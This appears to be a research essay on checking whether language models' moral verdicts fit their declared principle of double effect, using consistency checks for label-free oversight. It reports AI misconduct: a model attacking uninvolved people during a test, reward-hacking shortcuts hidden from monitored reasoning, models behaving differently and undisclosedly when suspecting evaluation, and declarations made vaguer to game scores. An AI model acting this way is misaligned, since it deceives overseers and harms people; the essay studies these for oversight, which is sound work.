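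The reports improved to 0.74 and 0.75 after the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate reporting for other characters. The training also raised the correlations for preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging for double effect, because testers usually care about a principle the model already has.

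More worryingly, a model's reports can become accurate later than its choices change. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B and measured it at different points in training. After 1,000 steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences but only 0.25 with its reports. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Until its reports improved, the model acted on preferences it could not accurately describe. A recently learned moral rule could similarly guide a model's verdicts before the model can declare it accurately. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their final reports tended to run opposite to their choices, which the researchers cannot explain. When Qwen3-32B was allowed to reason before answering, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, though the researchers tried this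 on only one training run.

Training a model's behaviour can also change how it describes its own morality. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) measured how models assessed themselves on moral dimensions such as care and loyalty. The average score rose from −0.32 in the original models to 0.04 in models misaligned with trivia data, and the self-assessments shifted again when the models were realigned. However, a double-effect test needs a stated rule, which these self-assessments don't provide.

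A search found no study that trains a rule about intended harm into a model. In such a study, a model trained to forbid harm as a means and permit it as a side effect could declare double effect because human writing connects those verdicts with the doctrine. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their preference weights at random. The tester should therefore train several copies of the model on different rules, including one that no philosopher defends, such as that harm is harder to justify as a side effect. If each copy declares the rule it was trained on, the declarations track the training.

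Numerical thresholds would make the test more precise. The tester could give each copy its own values for *s*, the number of lives an act must save to justify killing one person as a side effect, and *m*, the number it must save to justify killing one person as a means. A copy trained with *s* = 4 and *m* = 30 should give roughly those figures when asked in general terms. The dilemmas should avoid phrases such as "as a means to", or the model may learn to respond to the phrase instead of to whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

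### What access each test requires

| Test | Possible through a chat interface | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before, after and apart | All of it, unless the model always reasons first | A setting that switches off reasoning |
| Predicting new verdicts | All of it, with past verdicts pasted into the other model's prompt | Fine-tuning the other model on thousands of past answers |
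| Changing the principle by instruction | All of it | Control of the system prompt; with the weights, direct changes to the model's internal activity |
| Training in a known rule | Only the questions at the end | Fine-tuning, which the test needs; with the weights, a search for shared causes |

Researchers can fine-tune a model without having a copy of it. Plunkett and colleagues and Binder and colleagues both trained OpenAI's models through the company's service.

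### When a model passes all four

A model that passes could still have learned its verdicts and its declared principle separately, without using the principle to reach the verdicts. Plunkett and colleagues say their training may have taught the models to report the right weights without any process that examines how they choose. Atkinson and colleagues call such a model a "correct confabulator" because its account is accurate but does not come from the process it describes.

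They looked for the difference inside the network. They took Qwen3-32B at the early point, when its reports were poor, and at the late point, when they were good, and trained small sets of additional weights on top of each for new characters. They then estimated how much each part of these additions contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. They also tested whether the parts most important for one task could reproduce a given share of the effect on the other task. This took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate models.

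This suggests that accurate reports and choices can share a cause, but the method can't yet show whether they do in an individual model. The two groups' scores overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues warn that a low score is not strong evidence against a report's accuracy. In the main comparison, all the accurate models started from the late version and all the inaccurate ones from the early version, so some of the difference in scores may come from those starting points.

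Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue for a higher standard, under which introspection requires both information that is unavailable from the input alone and a representation within the model of its own states. They re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of everyday acts, some of them unethical, and learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from its internal activity. On one type of label, simple classifiers that saw only the text did as well as the model. On the other type, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label once the researchers removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text. A model might likewise succeed at predicting new verdicts without introspection if the stories alone make the usual verdict easy to guess.

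Researchers also disagree about how much introspection requires. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) reject a model's account of how it wrote a "creative" text as an example of introspection, but accept as a minimal example a model's correct inference of its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are. A double-effect test does not have to resolve this disagreement, because it is enough that one learned rule produces both the declared principle and the verdicts, whether or not the model represents that rule to itself.

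Cases that look like tests pose a more practical problem. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, told models the gender and race of a person in a dilemma either directly or through a logic puzzle. When models had to solve a hard puzzle to learn these details, decisions against that person rose by 4.4 percentage points on average, while decisions in the person's favour rose by only 0.9. Most models solved more than 93% of the puzzles, and the shift remained when the researchers counted only the correct solutions. Solving a puzzle may itself affect the decision, and three models, including GPT-4o, shifted the other way. Still, a runaway boxcar and five people on a track are an even plainer sign of a test than a label such as "Hispanic woman". A model might apply double effect to Evan and Dennis but ignore it when a hospital manager asks how to allocate staff, so the new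 pairs should include everyday requests where the model has to work out for itself that one person's loss produces the benefit.

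## Use in supervising a model without an answer key

The tester only compares a model's answers with one another, so none of the tests so far needs a list of correct verdicts. Conditional consistency could therefore be a tool for label-free oversight, which means checking or training a model without an answer key. Developers need such tools when a question is too hard for people to grade or when people disagree about the answer, as they do about double effect.

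### Finding mistakes without knowing the answers

Software engineers have long checked programs this way through metamorphic testing, in which they run a program on several related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues proposed using the same idea on AI systems that may outperform people. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, we know before anyone plays a match that at least one forecast is wrong, because a team can't win without surviving the group stage.

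In general, let *P* be a relation between inputs and *Q* a relation that must hold between the correct answers whenever *P* holds between the inputs. A model *f* is consistent if, for all inputs,

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

A single counterexample proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, though not which one.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on chess, legal decisions and forecasts. The chess engine Leela plays far better than any person, so nobody can reliably grade its evaluation of a position. But even a beginner knows that playing the only legal move can't change who is winning. In 400,000 positions, playing a forced move changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.05, on its scale from −1 to 1, in 6.3% of cases. Large errors were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook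 move, then put the chance at 0% after that move was played. In its first run, a search algorithm that looked for large errors found differences above 0.75 about nine times as often as random sampling did.

For the legal test, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record.

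The forecasting test used 380 questions about future events. The table shows how often the models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the results for GPT-4 when prompted to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
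| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities that can only rise (or only fall) over time do so in the forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 are both obsolete, but comparing them is still useful. GPT-4 broke the simpler rules much less often but did only slightly better on Bayes' rule, the most complex one. The researchers take this as a sign that harder checks may keep exposing errors as models improve.

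### Later label-free methods

Running such a check requires knowing a suitable rule first. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency*, object that this makes the checks hard to transfer between tasks, and they compare models with each other instead. They prove that if a reference model does better than guessing and its answers are independent of the other models' answers, then, given unlimited questions, the models that agree with it more often are also more accurate.

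Real models, especially those from the same family, tend to make the same mistakes. When Yuan and colleagues picked a single reference model at random, the results were unstable and could even be inversely related to the models' true accuracy. They therefore used all the models as references, gave the stronger ones more weight and dropped the weakest. Across three kinds of task and 16 models, the scores had an average correlation of 0.98 with scores based on correct answers.

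Disagreement between models can also flag a single answer as doubtful. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a model of the same size from a different family was as good a checker as a much stronger model on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but that a stronger checker worked better on open-ended trivia questions.

People who don't know the right answer can still help supervise a model by ruling out some of the wrong ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such rejections from experts to evaluate and train AI systems. This approach would suit double effect, because both sides of the dispute could reject a model that permits Evan's act and forbids Dennis's.

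### When the rule comes from the model

Fluri and colleagues could choose rules that everybody accepts. There is no such rule for a matched pair, because whether the two verdicts should agree is exactly what philosophers dispute. The declared principle, *D*, has to fill the gap:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂) and *D* ⇒ *Q*_D(*v*₁, *v*₂)

Here *P* means that the two stories differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the verdicts, and *Q*_D is the pattern of verdicts that the principle predicts.

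A violation proves that the model's declaration and verdicts conflict, but not which is wrong. Suppose a model declares the no-difference view, forbids Evan's act and permits Dennis's. A consequentialist would say the principle is right and one of the verdicts is wrong, while a believer in double effect would say both verdicts are right and the principle is wrong. In chess, a deeper analysis could settle which evaluation was mistaken, but no further analysis of Evan's story would resolve this disagreement.

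The conditional check has the advantage of not assuming, as Fluri and colleagues do in the original, that each question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths can't accept that assumption for moral dilemmas, but can still object to a model that declares one principle and judges by another, because this misleads people who rely on the declaration about what the model will do.

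The check is also less certain. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules without exceptions, so that every violation would be a real error, and accepted that they would miss some errors as a result. In a double-effect test, matched stories always differ in some small way, so a violation may come from how the stories were written and not from an error by the model.

### An alarm for human reviewers

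Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen proposals for moving staff and drugs between wards. Whenever a proposal would harm some patients and benefit others, a second model writes a version that switches whether the harm is a means to the benefit or a side effect. The screening model judges this version in a fresh conversation. If its verdicts on the two versions conflict with its declared principle, a person reviews the case.

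The check can't show which answer is wrong, but this matters little here because the reviewer can investigate. The reviewer might find that the model misread the proposal, or that its verdict depends on something it never declared. The second model may write bad counterparts, so the reviewer should see both versions and be able to dismiss the alarm.

Random errors could cause many false alarms. Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 proposals a day for which strict double effect predicts different verdicts, and each answer flips at random 10% of the time. A model that follows strict double effect faithfully would cause about 190 false alarms a day. If the hospital took the majority of three answers to each case, the number would fall to about 55.

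Some conflicts between a model's answers and its conduct are serious enough to outweigh that drawback. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people uninvolved in the test it was taking. In simulated replications, the model often carried out attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. An alarm that compared its answers with its actions could have flagged those cases.

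The absence of an alarm is much less informative, because a model that applies a bad principle consistently will never trigger one. In Scanlon's example, a hospital withholds a drug from one patient so that five others can have the patient's organs. A model that declares the no-difference view could approve both this and withholding the drug to give it to five other patients, and its verdicts would not conflict. Simple rules are especially easy to apply consistently. Fluri and colleagues think that GPT-3.5-turbo broke the bail rule so rarely because each suspect's record had only a few features, and they warn that its decisions were not necessarily correct. The hospital should therefore also review a random sample of the cases that raise no alarm.

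### Comparing models

A developer might want to publish the score so that customers can compare models. But models that declare different principles face tests of different difficulty. Consider a pair in which the good is large enough to justify the side effect, and a model that decides each verdict by tossing a coin:

| Declared principle | Patterns of verdicts that fit (of 4) | Score from coin tosses |
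|---|---|---|
| Strict double effect | 1 | 25% |
| No-difference view, no threshold given | 2 | 50% |
| Comparative double effect, no thresholds given | 3 | 75% |

A model can therefore improve its score by declaring a vaguer principle. The model in the earlier invented example scored 80% on the discriminating pairs when it declared strict double effect. If it had declared only that harm is harder to justify as a means, the same verdicts would have scored 100%, because it never permitted a means case while forbidding the matching side-effect case. A model can also score well by giving every case the same answer, so the test needs control cases with obvious answers.

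Comparisons between models are fairer when the models declare the same principle with the same thresholds. The most useful comparison may be between two versions of one model, since a drop in score after an update would be a sign that the update had changed the verdicts, the declaration or both. The developer could find out which by scoring the new verdicts against both the old and new declarations.

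The method of Yuan and colleagues can't replace these comparisons, because their proof assumes that every question has a correct answer. Without correct answers, it would rank models by how popular their verdicts are. If four of five models give the verdicts that double effect implies, the fifth will agree least with the others and rank last, even if it holds the no-difference view and applies it perfectly.

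Even a fair comparison measures only consistency. If one model scores 95% and another 85%, customers learn which one is better described by its own declaration. They still have to read the declarations to decide which model they want.

### Training on the score

A developer could also reward a model during training whenever its verdicts fit its declared principle. There is some evidence that coherence is a useful training signal for moral judgment. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses an algorithm that labels moral cases without human help by looking for labels that fit together according to the model itself. On two benchmarks, the algorithm did better than ordinary pretrained models and chatbots. Models trained on its labels did at least as well as models trained on human labels.

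The benchmarks had reference answers, so the result shows that coherent labels tend to match common moral opinion where such an opinion exists. But coherence alone is not enough to decide double-effect cases, because always distinguishing means from side effects is as coherent as never doing so.

In another study, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), models were trained to argue well about moral conflicts, with a reward that came from the model's own judgments in a tournament between answers. After training, their verdicts were more stable under reordering and their answers more decisive. But they accepted users' framing of a situation more often on a test of sycophancy, and they got worse at interpreting the morals of fables. A rise in consistency is therefore not evidence of better moral judgment. The reward was for argument quality, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if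 developers rewarded consistency directly.

Another problem with rewarding conditional consistency is that a model can earn the reward by changing either its verdicts or its declaration. The declaration is probably easier to change, because it is a short answer to one kind of question while the verdicts cover many situations. Training might then produce a model that makes the same judgments as before but makes its declaration vaguer.

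*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Solutions with signs of a shortcut became 26% more common during training, so the penalty on the model's reasoning hid the behaviour without reducing it. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was why it stopped discussing them in the first run. The comparison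 with declared principles is inexact, because a declared principle is an answer to a question and not a record of reasoning. But in both cases training rewards or penalises a model's account of its behaviour, and the account can change while the behaviour stays the same.

The developer could prevent this by collecting the declaration before training and holding it fixed, so that only changes to the verdicts earn a reward. But suppose a model declares the no-difference view and reliably refuses to let one patient die for the sake of his organs. The declaration may be a poor description of how the model judges, as it was for the people who denied any difference between cases they had just rated differently. Training the verdicts to fit the declaration would then teach the model to approve of letting the patient die. To avoid this, somebody would have to decide in advance whether the model should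 follow the declared principle. The developer would then be choosing the model's principle, and might as well train on it directly.

The benefits may also be narrow. In Fluri and colleagues' forecasting test, prompting GPT-4 to consider the opposite question made it contradict itself less often on opposite questions but more often on reworded ones. The researchers used the prompt as a simple substitute for training, and they call the result a small bit of evidence. Still, a developer who trains a model on means and side effects should keep other checks out of training, such as pairs that contrast actions with omissions, and see whether consistency on those improves too.

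Training is the hardest of the three uses to justify. It also weakens the other two, because once a model has learned to pass a check, passing it is poorer evidence of anything else.

### Models that suspect a test

A score can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

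A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. In its own audits, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how large these effects were, or whether they made the model's behaviour look better or worse.

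Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Boxcar dilemmas are obvious tests, so a model's score on them may show how well it can apply its principle, but not how often it does so in practice. An alarm that runs on real requests has less of this problem, although the counterparts are invented and may also look like tests.

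### Alternatives

Instead of asking the model for a principle, a tester could use the principles its developer has published. Training the model cannot change these, and a verdict that conflicts with them clearly counts against the model. For example, Anthropic's published constitution for Claude includes a line on behaving consistently whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. A tester could check this by presenting the same case once as an obvious exam question and once within an ordinary task. The approach works for double effect only if the developer has taken a position on harm as a means. Even then, the test measures obedience to the developer, and critics of the developer's position will dispute the standard just as they would dispute the must-match or must-differ rule.

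A model's judgments can be tested for transitivity without any declared or published principle. If a model judges act A at least as wrong as B, and B at least as wrong as C, it should judge A at least as wrong as C. Wasson and colleagues illustrate a failure with three military targets. Attacking the first would distress civilians, attacking the second would damage an ally's tanks, and attacking the third would destroy a religious site. If a model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, it can't be ranking them by how wrong they are.

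The same test would work on the boxcar stories. A model that judges Frank's act worse than Evan's, Evan's worse than Dennis's, and Dennis's worse than Frank's has made an error that people on both sides of the dispute can recognise. In this respect transitivity is closer than conditional consistency to the rules of Fluri and colleagues. Models differ a lot on such tests. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2's choices followed a single ranking in 10 of 12 sets, 6 of them decisively, while DeepSeek's followed one in 9 sets, none decisively. These choices came from the probabilities of the models' first words, before any reasoning, so the models might do better if they could reason first.

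A transitivity test accepts any ranking, including one that rates Dennis's act as worse than Frank's for no reason. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that a process without moral content could also produce a consistent ranking. The test is still a useful first step, because a model with no stable ranking is unlikely to be following any principle that depends on one.

Developers could also train models to follow whatever principles they receive. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, taught five open models to write a draft, criticise it against a list of principles and then revise it. The models first learned the format from examples mostly written by GPT-4.1. In a second phase, a judge model rewarded them when the revision was better than the draft, and penalised them if their drafts became worse than the original model's. Each training prompt came with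 a random selection of principles, so the models had to learn to apply principles in general.

The judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of models with an ordinary system prompt in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons on principles the trained models had not seen in training. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles. However, many of the principles concerned manner, such as being friendly, and a judge can prefer one answer to another when neither follows the principle. Bell and colleagues left out legal questions because they had trouble validating the judge on them, which is a reason for caution about moral disputes.

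Testers could check a model trained this way with the earlier test in which they instruct it to follow a different principle. That test needs no judge model and doesn't rely on the model's description of itself, but someone still has to choose the principle the model will use in deployment.

Finally, testers could grade a model's moral reasoning instead of its verdicts, as Snoswell and colleagues recommend. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, 28 measured consistency, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. A grader can catch problems that don't lower a consistency score, such as a repugnant principle or a misread story. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. A careful grader could reject those justifications even if the model gave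 them every time.

A well-made argument can support a bad verdict. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the judge rated arguments much as human annotators did, yet rewarding models for arguments it rated highly did not improve their moral judgment. Graders who disagree about double effect may also mark the same argument differently, so they should assess whether it is accurate and relevant to the case without marking it down for its conclusion. If the grades cover the model's private reasoning, the developer should not use them in training. For the same reason, Google does not penalise what its models write there.
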